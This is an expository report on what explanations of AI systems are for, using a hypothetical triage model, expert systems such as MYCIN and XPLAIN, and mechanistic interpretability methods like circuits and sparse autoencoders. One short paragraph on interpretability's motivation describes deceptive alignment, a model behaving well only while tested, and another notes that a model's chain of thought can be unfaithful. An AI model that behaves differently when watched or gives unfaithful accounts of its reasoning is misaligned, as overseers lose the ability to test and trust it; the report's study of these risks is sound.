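# What explanations of AI systems should be for: user understanding, internal mechanisms or oversight

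## Who asks for an explanation, and what they want to know

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The problem first became prominent with the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine and geology. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the builders of these systems needed explanations both to test them and to get users to trust them. Those two purposes never fully merged. Auditors, regulators and the people whom AI decisions affect have since added their own demands.

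In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses a model that scores arriving patients for urgency and sorts them into priority levels. A 71-year-old woman comes in with chest discomfort, and the model gives her low priority. The nurse on duty has about two minutes and wants to know whether to follow the model. The engineer who maintains the model wants to know what computation produced the score. The hospital's auditor wants to know whether the model performs poorly for a whole group of patients that may include her.

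Any of them might ask, "Why did she get a low score?" Suppose the true answer is that her pulse is normal, and that with a pulse above 110 she would have ranked near the top. The nurse can use this at once. The woman takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so a normal pulse is weak evidence that she is well, and the nurse moves her up the queue. The engineer already knew that pulse is an input, so the answer adds almost nothing. The engineer needs to know what the model does with the pulse value and whether the medication list affects the score. The auditor needs the outcomes of several thousand patients, and this answer covers only one. Answers meant for the engineer or the auditor would, in turn, be less useful to the nurse. A trace of the score through the model would take up the two minutes the nurse has without helping. The auditor's statistics might make the nurse more wary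 of the score, but they could not settle what to do for this woman.

The conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a real model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and rated those with asthma as lower risk. Doctors considered patients with asthma high-risk and treated them aggressively, which presumably explains why fewer of them died in the records. The answer "because the patient has asthma" was therefore a true explanation of the low score, but a terrible reason to withhold treatment.

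### What a trained network contains

The engineer's question sounds like one that reading the program would answer. For a neural network it mostly doesn't.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The patient's data enter as numbers and pass through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule, for instance replacing any negative total with zero:

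$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is the constant, and *a* is the unit's activation, the number it passes on. Say one unit receives 0.5 for pulse, 0.7 for age and 1 for "takes a beta-blocker", with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.02 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 0.60 + 0.28 + 0.02 − 0.50, so the activation is 0.40. Without the drug it would be 0.38. The drug hardly affects this unit's activation, though it may have more effect on some other unit among thousands. Activations from one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the output, the urgency score. Activations change from patient to patient, even though the network uses the same weights for everyone.

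A training program sets the network's weights, which start at random values. It repeatedly runs past patients through the network, compares each score with what happened to the patient, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The engineers' code consists of this procedure and the layer arithmetic, and much the same code with other weights could flag fraudulent card payments. So the code shows how the score is calculated but not why this woman scored low. The engineer can also print out every weight, but nothing indicates what each one represents. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Such a program exists only as machine instructions, without the readable code the programmer wrote.

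Expert systems had rules written in plain symbols, and a program could easily list the ones it had applied, but this did not guarantee that anyone understood the answer. According to Preece and colleagues, developers often found these traces hard to interpret, and end users could make little of them because the reasoning looked nothing like a human specialist's.

The hospital model is a classifier. In a single pass through the network, it produces one output from a set of options that its designers fixed in advance. A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. This complicates the question "why did it say that?", because the question doesn't refer to a single output.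 Unlike the hospital model, a language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. Many write a chain of thought, a reasoning text that comes before the answer. The same next-token procedure produces this text, which can sound sensible without being faithful, meaning without describing what actually caused the answer.

### An answer to somebody's question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a definition that suits the hospital well: "An explanation is an answer to a why-question" (Van Fraassen 1980, *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*). He illustrates it with a story in which a guest at a country house asks why a tower must cast such a long shadow over the terrace at teatime. The host replies that he built the tower to a height in feet that matched the age a dead queen would have reached, and that the shadow's length follows from that height and the angle of the sun. A housemaid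 later tells the guest that the host built the tower that high so its shadow would fall every evening on the terrace, where he had once declared his love to a wohe later killed. The host uses the tower's height to explain the shadow, while the housemaid uses the shadow to explain the height. In the preceding chapter of the same book, *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, Van Fraassen calls the term "explains" "radically context-dependent".

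Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this tradition into AI research with a survey of more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. His most relevant finding here is that people rarely ask only why something happened. They ask why it happened *rather than* something else, and they often leave the alternative unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a fine answer if the alternative was leaving it closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

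The hospital staff have the same problem. The nurse's full question is why this woman ranks low rather than high. The engineer asks why these inputs led to this score rather than the higher one that her medication should have produced, and the auditor asks why patients like her rank low when equally sick patients do not. In Miller's account, the quality of an answer depends mostly on the person who receives it, whom he calls the explainee. He even holds that extracting a chain of causes from a system and displaying it does not necessarily explain anything. An engineer might reasonably reply that they had asked for exactly that chain of causes.

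Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if the asker's interests decide everything, as Van Fraassen's theory seems to allow, anything can count as an explanation. If something else rules out the bad ones, the theory needs an objective standard, which Van Fraassen did not want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* suggest that the problem is smaller than it looks, because much of the apparent dependence on context disappears once someone states the missing contrast. That seems right for the hospital. The nurse's situation determines which question needs an answer, but not whether a pulse of 110 would have changed the score, which anyone can check by changing the number and running the model again.

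What an explanation should cover depends largely on who is asking for it. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) ask to whom a machine learning system is interpretable, instead of whether it is interpretable, and list six roles around such a system, from the people who create it to the people whose data trained it. The roles can be hard to tell apart in practice. In their own medical example, the researchers could not agree whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. A lender, for example, may not want loan applicants to understand its model too well, in case they game it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 survey, adds that one person's needs change over time. A doctor who is new to a risk model wants an overview of it, and later, when seeing a patient, wants the reasons for that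 patient's score.

Oversight is the work of checking an AI system and acting on the result, by approving, correcting, stopping, investigating or contesting. An overseer is anyone who does that work, including the nurse, the engineer, the auditor, and the woman if she disputes her place in the queue. An overseer does not have to be an explainee. The auditor, for example, could compare scores with outcomes without ever receiving an account of how the model works. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls such testing by qualified experts "verification" and separates it from any claim about a system's internals.

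### Words that researchers use differently

"Explainability" and "interpretability" are both common terms in this field, but there is no agreement on whether they differ. As recently as October 2026, Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, described the terminology as inconsistent. Of the 15 practitioners and researchers questioned for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 said the two words were interchangeable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use explainability for *why* a system gave an output and interpretability for *how* it works inside. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) likewise reserves interpretability for a model's inner workings and makes it independent of knowledge about the subject matter, so what the nurse knows about beta-blockers is irrelevant. Miller treats the words as equivalent and defines both by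 how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Under that definition, the nurse's knowledge could matter a good deal.

Preece and colleagues attribute the confusion over terms to the mix of communities involved. Theorists tend to prefer "interpretability", developers use both "interpretability" and "explainability", and people concerned with fairness and accountability add "intelligibility" and "legibility". This report follows Miller in using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. "Mechanistic interpretability" refers only to the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network into parts and causal steps that people can understand. A post hoc explanation is produced after the output, either by a separate method or by the model itself. The sentence about the woman's pulse would be post hoc if someone had found it by varying her data and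 watching how the score changed.

### Three ways to test an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a system does not need explanations if its mistakes have no serious consequences or if long experience has shown that it works, as with sorting mail by postal code. They argue that explanations are needed when the people who set the task could not write down everything they care about. For example, a hospital can train a model to predict who will need intensive care, but it cannot list in advance every way the prediction might mislead a nurse.

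Where an explanation is needed, how would anyone know that it is any good? Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of test.

*Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. Nurses would sort patients with and without the explanations, and the researchers would count how many wrongly ranked patients the nurses caught. The paper adds that an important baseline is how much explanations from other people help with the same job. This evidence is the most direct and the most expensive to collect. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that researchers who work on language rarely attempt this kind of evaluation.

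*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so volunteers can stand in for nurses. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. They might also read an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If the model places the woman too low, a volunteer who predicted this gets full marks, but the test does not measure whether the volunteer would have noticed the mistake.

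*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead measure a formal property as a proxy for quality. If the property is sparsity, an explanation that cites three inputs scores better than one that cites thirty. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses the same label for something different, measuring how well an explanation reflects the model. An explanation that scores well on sparsity can do badly on this measure because it misdescribes the computation, while an accurate one can run to thousands of terms.

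Researchers usually choose among these tests based on what they already believe explanations are for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour, and reports a growing push to judge explanations by their usefulness for particular goals instead. People also disagree about whom explanations should be useful to, and for what, which leaves three views.

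Researchers in explanation-aware computing, a programme with workshops from 2005, hold that a system should be able to explain itself to the people it solves problems with. The natural test of such an explanation is whether it helps those people understand and work better. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how trained networks work "by uncovering their underlying mechanisms" (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). Here the natural test is whether the explanation matches the network's computation, regardless of who reads it. On the oversight view, an explanation's value depends on how much it improves decisions, so the natural test is whether a nurse, engineer or auditor catches more of the model's mistakes with the explanation than without it.

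## The view that explanations should help people and systems solve problems together

The hope that a computer system could explain itself to its user predates explanation-aware computing and goes back to expert systems. An important example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. MYCIN could answer questions about its own reasoning, but when researchers tried to use those answers, they found that the answers left out a lot. Explanation-aware computing grew out of attempts to supply the missing information.

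### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules from experts, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give the example that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one, then tried to establish their conditions, which often required further rules. When it needed a fact about the patient, it prompted the doctor.

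The doctor could type WHY at any prompt. In a sample consultation, the fifteenth prompt is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays the rule that MYCIN is testing. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not begin in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning and shows that MYCIN uses the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the point about oxygen, it lists rule 27 and the strength of the evidence. If the doctor asks about the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the earlier question.

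MYCIN's explanations came from a fairly simple mechanism. The system recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including why a rule had failed, and the explanation routines looked up the relevant entries and translated them into English. Scott and colleagues list nine kinds of question that such routines should handle, including why the system did not use a particular piece of information.

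### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of this approach when he tried to teach with it. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, on the reasonable assumption that rules good enough to advise a doctor would also instruct a student. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes a rule that forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight. MYCIN could display this rule and show when it had applied, but it could not explain the reason for it, because the program nowhere recorded that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that the rule had puzzled him enough to write an essay about it in April 1975, three months after he joined the project.

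Adding the missing steps is hard. A student who hears about the teeth can ask how the drug gets into them, and after a few more questions the answer involves the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that an explanation can stop once it reaches something the student already accepts, such as the fact that people dislike black teeth. The stopping point therefore depends on the student, but MYCIN's rules contained nothing about students. The missing steps were also hard to get from experts. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or took so long to think of reasons that they clearly hadn't been using those reasons.

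A trace could also be accurate without helping the user understand anything. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in, so the true answer to "Why did you consider this disease before that one?" was often a rule number. Clancey's later system, NEOMYCIN, stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. According to *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a user who wondered why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital could then learn that the system was filling in the patient's medical history.

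*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the same problem in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In spring 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it proposed a temporary reduction. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could list its steps, but the list for one patient had steps such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding a thyroid condition to the "reasons of reduction". Much of this was bookkeeping that a doctor would find more confusing than useful, and it barely showed that the dose was about to go down.

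Swartout compared the problem to baking, where a cook can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why it calls for baking powder. A programmer needs reasons to write a program, but the program runs without them, so the code doesn't include them. His solution was XPLAIN, a second program that wrote the digitalis program. It started with the goal of administering digitalis and split this into smaller and smaller steps, using medical facts and general principles. One fact was that high blood calcium and too much digitalis can both cause the same dangerous heart rhythm. One principle was that a patient should get less of a drug if some condition makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN recorded which facts and principles had led to each step. When a user asked why the dose was lower, the answer came from that record and gave the actual reason for the step.

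An easier option was for programmers to write the explanations in advance. Swartout objected that people could then change the code without changing the text, or the reverse, so nobody could guarantee that the program did what its explanation claimed. His objection is relevant again now that language models write explanations.

### Partners on an unfinished problem

The workshops on explanation-aware computing (ExaCt) began with a 2005 symposium of the AAAI, an association for AI research, according to the preface to *Explanation-aware Computing* (Roth-Berghofer, Leake and Cassens, 2012). *myEACBR* (Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen) sums up the aim as "software systems being smart in interactions with their users".

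The workshops gave the user a larger role than MYCIN did. A doctor using MYCIN supplied facts when prompted and received a conclusion. *Explanation-aware Computing, ECAI 2012 workshop, Call for papers* (Roth-Berghofer, 2012) describes systems as "partners in interactive socio-technical processes, with incomplete and changing problem descriptions". Either the user or the system may take the next step in solving the problem, and each can explain things to the other. A system might also use explanations itself, for instance to guide its learning.

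The best argument for this view is that a problem may be described incompletely, and often only a person on the spot can see the mistake. Suppose the woman's record in the previous section's hospital example doesn't list her beta-blocker because another clinic prescribed it. The model may have scored the record sensibly, but the record was wrong. An engineer who understood every step of the network's computation would only confirm that it had handled a normal pulse in the usual way. The nurse can catch the error if she learns that the score depended on the pulse, and the system can use what she knows if it lets her add the drug and see a new score.

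Southwick had already complained that expert systems required users to pose their problem properly at the start. He preferred programs that criticised the user's own solution. With ATTENDING, an anaesthetist entered a plan for a patient, and the program commented on its good points, its risks and the alternatives. ONCOCIN compared a physician's plan for cancer treatment with its own and explained the significant differences. In both, the doctor had to make a plan first, and the explanation concentrated on the points where doctor and program disagreed. Southwick also reports Stephen Draper's argument against trying to work out the ideal explanation in advance. If a commuter and a tourist both ask where the train leaves from, the commuter presumably needs to know the platform and the tourist the station, but the wording of the question doesn't show which answer is needed.

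Researchers in the programme divide such an exchange among a user, an originator and an explainer. The originator is the part of the software that solves the problem, and the explainer accounts for what the originator did. In MYCIN, the originator was the program that applied the rules, and the explainer was the set of routines that searched its records. Clancey's difficulty was that his explainer had no knowledge beyond what the originator needed. An explainer could also fail in the opposite way, by using extensive medical knowledge to give a clear but wrong account of what the originator had done.

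### Five goals and five kinds

In 2005, Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt proposed five goals that a user might have for an explanation, and later papers from the same circle took them up. The hospital questions in the table are illustrations.

| Goal | What the explanation should make clear | A question the nurse might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How the system reached its answer | What lowered her score? |
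| Justification | Why the answer is a good one | Why is it safe for her to wait? |
| Relevance | Why a question matters | Why do I need to enter her medication? |
| Conceptualisation | What a term means | What does "stable" mean on this form? |
| Learning | Something about the subject itself | How do heart drugs affect the pulse? |

MYCIN's WHY served the relevance goal, and GUIDON the learning goal. The seemingly minor goal of conceptualisation came up in Swartout's trial in 1979, when a user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included a patient whose kidneys were abnormal but not changing. That user might easily have entered the wrong answer and received a badly calculated dose.

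Transparency and justification are the two goals most likely to conflict. For Swartout's user, a transparent answer would have included the number by which the program multiplied the dose, while a justification would have mentioned the surgery. Lillehaug and colleagues say that transparency is typically a goal for experts and justification a goal for non-experts. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, go further and say that justification is often preferable because showing the reasoning steps can be counterproductive.

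One of Clancey's own examples shows the risk in that preference. Teachers long told medical students to imagine bacteria eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the story, yet it still helps students remember a correct rule. Had the rule been wrong, the story would have sounded just as convincing. In the 1970s Clancey thought of such reasons as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he was calling them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people see why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but don't prove it right.

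Lillehaug and colleagues summarise Roth-Berghofer's classification of the answers into five kinds of explanation. A *conceptual* explanation connects an unfamiliar concept with familiar ones. A *why*-explanation gives a cause or a justification, a *how*-explanation sets out the causal chain behind an event, and a *purpose*-explanation describes what something is for. A *cognitive* explanation explains or predicts the behaviour of an intelligent system. One goal can require several kinds. For example, a new nurse who wants to know why a patient can safely wait may first need to learn what a beta-blocker is. The why-explanation is an awkward category because it combines causes and justifications, which the list of goals separates.

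Roth-Berghofer and Cassens then linked the kinds of explanation to the places where a case-based system keeps its knowledge: its stored cases, its measure of similarity, its knowledge of how to adapt an old solution, and its vocabulary. This is probably the most practical part of the theory for a designer, because it indicates where to find the material for an explanation.

### A dinner and a hospital ward

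Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by looking for similar problems in the past and reusing what worked. myCBR is a tool for building such systems, and Lillehaug and colleagues wrote an add-on, myEACBR, that explains its results. They tried it on a collection of recorded dinners, with details such as who ate, what they ate and what it cost. In their example, the user describes a dinner by two attributes, the person eating and the price in Norwegian kroner. The add-on shows that a stored dinner is 75% similar. It matches completely on the person and 50% on the price. myCBR combines the two with a weighted sum:

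$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 = 0.5 \times 1.00 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.75$$

The total of 75% implies that the two weights are equal. If the person had counted for 80% and the price for 20%, the same dinner would have scored 90%.

The user can open the total to see the scores for the two attributes, and open each score to see a description of the function that produced it. A user who cares more about money than company can then see that this dinner's total is too high for them. The add-on can also explain what "person" or "cost" means. It fetches text from the dictionary database WordNet, Wikipedia, Wiktionary and the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha, and shows the source beside each explanation. Lillehaug and colleagues acknowledge that a novice would understand the price score better from a graph than from a description of the function, and that definitions from four sources may not fit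 together. Wikipedia's definition of cost may also differ from the one the similarity function uses.

CREEK, the system that Kofod-Petersen and colleagues describe, gets its definitions from the same network of concepts that it reasons with. Researchers tested it on hospital wards, where it had to recognise what kind of situation was under way. It supports three of the five goals: transparency, justification and conceptualisation. In one example it matches a new situation to an old one, and the user can follow the links between them on a diagram. Both situations include the same person, labelled SPL8, and the same two roles, a group leader and someone responsible for an examination. The user can look up SPL8 and find that this is a nurse located in a doctor's office.

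CREEK also rates the times of the two situations, 10:02 and 10:40, as 95% similar. To justify this, it shows that times in its records run from 09:50 to 16:10. The explanation makes a small error visible. CREEK stores times as whole numbers, so 10:59 and 11:00 become 1059 and 1100, which are 41 apart instead of 1. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues note that this misrepresents time but consider it good enough for matching. They may be right, but a user who saw only "95% similar" would not know enough to disagree.

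### Questions from a meeting room

The dinner and ward examples show what a system could explain, and a paper by Sebastian Bader in Roth-Berghofer and colleagues' 2012 workshop volume looked at what people asked. Bader used a meeting room at the University of Rostock where a system inferred what people were trying to do and controlled the lamps, projectors and screens accordingly. Twenty-three people used the room in three increasingly complex situations, from simple use of the lab to a lecture with several projectors, and wrote down any questions they had. About 90% said they liked the automatic help. Participants asked why a lamp had dimmed, why their slides had gone to a particular screen, why other slides had not moved, and what would happen next.

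Earlier research had identified "why" and "why not" questions. The participants added questions about time, such as why the projector hadn't turned off *yet*. The system probably waits until a projector has been idle for a while because projectors shouldn't switch on and off repeatedly. Someone who doesn't know this may conclude that the projector is broken instead of leaving it alone. A list of the rules that have fired so far doesn't answer the question, because the person is asking about something that hasn't happened yet.

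Bader then built a program to answer some of the questions. In his main example, a user called Alice stands near a lamp. One rule would set the lamp to full brightness because she is there, and another would set every lamp to half brightness because the room is occupied. The system averages the two, setting the lamp to 75%. The program uses a stored graph of rules, goals and actions to generate a few English sentences describing the two rules, the purpose of each and how the system combined them.

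For "why not" questions, it distinguishes three situations. A higher-priority rule may have overruled the one that would have produced the expected result, the averaging may have changed the result, or no rule for the expected result may have been active because its conditions weren't met. In the third situation, the explanation has to describe what would meet those conditions. Bader found this the hardest part because it is sometimes difficult to work out which missing condition mattered. He describes the current answers as rather general.

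Another 14 people read the lamp example and rated the generated answers. They found them understandable and natural, with about the right amount of detail. Most also wanted to know how the system combined the competing rules, which the prototype had left out and Bader added later. These people wanted the lights to work properly, but they were asking about a step in the computation, which is evidence against the idea that only experts want transparency. However, they weren't typical users, since most had used the room before and already knew something about the control system.

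### From WHY commands to conversation

Explanation research since then has moved closer to the aims of the ExaCt workshops. Miller's 2019 survey describes everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social. Bader's "why not" questions are contrastive almost by definition. Clancey ran into the problem of selection with the tetracycline rule, where a complete account would have been useless and someone had to choose the one or two steps worth mentioning. By "social", Miller means that people explain things in conversation and fit what they say to what they think the other person believes.

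Rohlfing and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, criticise AI research for treating the person who receives an explanation as passive. In their account, the two sides build the explanation together. The explainer adapts to signs of what the other person has understood, and the other person is expected to give those signs. Human-centred explainable AI starts from a similar point, emphasising that users' needs change over time. On this view, if the nurse replies that the woman takes a beta-blocker, what happens next matters more than the first sentence of the explanation she was given.

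MYCIN's designers could offer very little of this. They had to make the program restate each WHY question in full so that the doctor could see how it had interpreted the question. A language model can respond to follow-up questions in ordinary words, rephrase an answer for a newcomer and use a fact the user mentions in passing. This makes the partnership the workshops described much easier to build than it was in 2012.

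Swartout's objection to ready-made text applies even more strongly to language models. When programmers wrote the explanations in advance, somebody could read them all and compare them with the code. A language model writes a new explanation each time, and its account of its own answer may not be faithful. The model is better suited to explaining a separate originator. A designer could connect it to the hospital's scoring model, so that it answers the nurse's question about a faster pulse by rerunning the score. Its answer would then include at least one fact about the originator that anyone could check.

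### When nobody wrote the rules

The explainers in this tradition could draw on rules, cases and categories that people had written, and the hospital's network has none. XPLAIN could justify each step because the program that wrote its code recorded the principle behind each step. Engineers could likewise log every change that a training program makes to every weight, but the log would contain the network's errors and the adjustments, with no medical reason for any of them.

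A defender can answer that, as Clancey himself discovered, readable rules didn't contain their justifications either. Somebody had to add the medical knowledge that justified the tetracycline rule, and somebody can add the same knowledge to an explainer that runs alongside a neural network. Defining terms, teaching users about heart drugs and answering the nurse's question about the faster pulse don't require access to the weights.

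The answer works for those purposes, but less well for justification. MYCIN's explainer at least had access to the rule it had to justify, whereas with a network, someone must first find out what the score depended on. The pneumonia model from the previous section, for example, rated patients with asthma as lower risk. An explainer with medical knowledge but without that information could justify an asthma patient's low score by pointing to the patient's age or clear breathing, and the doctor would not learn that asthma had lowered the score. A trustworthy justification of a trained network's output therefore requires some transparency first. "Must an explanation match the computation behind the answer?" covers whether post hoc methods can provide it.

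### What the studies measured

A more damaging complaint is that researchers rarely tested whether these explanations helped anyone do anything. Lillehaug and colleagues say they did not formally test their explanations. Swartout recorded and transcribed his trial but did not formally analyze it. Bader's 14 participants rated sentences about a lamp, but nobody checked whether they could use those sentences to fix a lamp that wasn't working properly.

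This is partly defensible, because these were mostly demonstrations that a program could generate explanations at all. A small informal trial is a reasonable way to find out what people ask, such as why the projector is still on. Later researchers in case-based reasoning have also run proper comparisons. *Cases Are King*, a user study of explanations that show people a similar past case, measured how good and convincing people found the explanations and how much they trusted them. The type of explanation affected all these ratings, while the similarity of the past case affected how convincing and trustworthy people found the explanations. Whether people used the system in a single exchange or a conversation made no important difference.

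This last result counts against the view that dialogue improves explanations in general. It counts less against the ExaCt position, which is based on problems that the user can't fully describe at the start. *Cases Are King* allows that conversation may be necessary to draw out the description of such problems. But even if conversation had clearly done better on these measures, the main question would still be open, because people can find an explanation convincing when the system is wrong. The experiments in "Do explanations help people notice when a system is wrong?" test this directly.

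In 1991, Southwick proposed a tougher standard, judging explanations by whether users could act on a conclusion or reject it. He warned that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. By this standard, an explanation should let the nurse distinguish this patient, whose normal pulse comes from a drug, from the next one, whose normal pulse is a good sign.

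## The view that explanations should describe the computation inside the model

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two networks. The first ranks patients as less urgent if their pulse is normal, whatever else is in the record. The second does the same unless the record lists a drug that slows the heart. If none of the 2,000 patients in the hospital's test data took such a drug, the two networks could give them all the same scores. The hospital would learn that both work well on those patients, but not which one is safe for a woman on a beta-blocker.

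Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to get that information from the network itself. A common motivation, which Williams and colleagues describe, is that many different algorithms can perform the same task, so success at the task doesn't show which one a network has learned. Two networks that give the same output on every test may differ on the next input, and someone who knew both computations could work out where. The hospital could add test patients on beta-blockers, but only if someone had already thought to include them.

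Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the example of CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this problem. A post hoc method that highlights the important part of the picture would point to the label, but wouldn't show why CLIP relied on it more than on the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures and to text, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other objects. The label test can be run without access to the internals, but knowing about these neurons gives researchers a reason to try it.

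The argument matters more if a model might behave well only while people are testing it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to this problem, known as deceptive alignment. Such a model would also behave well in further tests of the same kind, so those tests would not show how it behaves afterwards.

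### Curves in an image classifier

Researchers were looking for meaningful structure inside neural networks by the 1980s, but the current programme builds mainly on the "circuits" work that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2020. They proposed studying a network much as a biologist studies an organism, by finding its parts and working out what each does. Kästner and Crook use the group's analysis of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as their main example of this approach.

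Olah's team generated images that activated particular neurons as strongly as possible, then used these images to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families. One family seemed to respond to curves. The researchers traced its connections back towards the input and found that neurons detecting small striped patches fed neurons detecting lines, which fed the curve detectors. This circuit had about 50,000 parameters (weights and constants), but a few sentences could describe what it did.

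To check whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons kept responding. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the description, and it responded to images much as the trained one did. This is an unusually demanding check, since a badly wrong description would probably have produced a circuit that didn't work.

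### Why a single neuron is the wrong unit

Language models are harder to study this way because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts.

An imaginary layer has only two neurons and represents three concepts. "Violins" activates only the first neuron, "taxes" activates only the second, and "Texas" activates both in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. If the first neuron's activation is 3, the text might be about violins or Texas. Looking at both neurons helps, but some ambiguity can remain. Activations of 3 and 4 fit Texas at a strength of 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4, but they also fit violins at a strength of 3 together with taxes at a strength of 4.

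A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to sort out such mixtures. It takes the list of activations, *a*, and assigns a strength *f* of zero or more to each of a large number of features. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the patterns, *d*, each multiplied by its strength:

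$$\hat{a} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Training adjusts the patterns and the rule for assigning strengths so as to reduce this loss:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its strength. With λ at 0.1, using Texas alone gives no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.5. Using violins and taxes together also gives no error, but the penalty is 0.7, so training favours Texas. Turning every feature off would remove the penalty but leave an error of 25. Researchers usually fix the length of the patterns, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the patterns longer and the strengths smaller.

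The penalty works if only a few of the network's concepts are relevant at a time, which seems reasonable for most text. In this example, a document about taxes on violins would still get the wrong label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that an autoencoder finds one sparse description of the activations, but there may be others, and the network may not use the one it finds.

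The autoencoder also doesn't name its features, so people or another language model label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers often check a label by testing whether it predicts which other texts will activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues warn that even random structure can score well on this check, so a convincing label isn't enough to establish what the feature does.

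### From features to a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out an identifiable step of a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, where they worked. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder learns to compute a block of neurons' output from the block's input, so it can replace the block.

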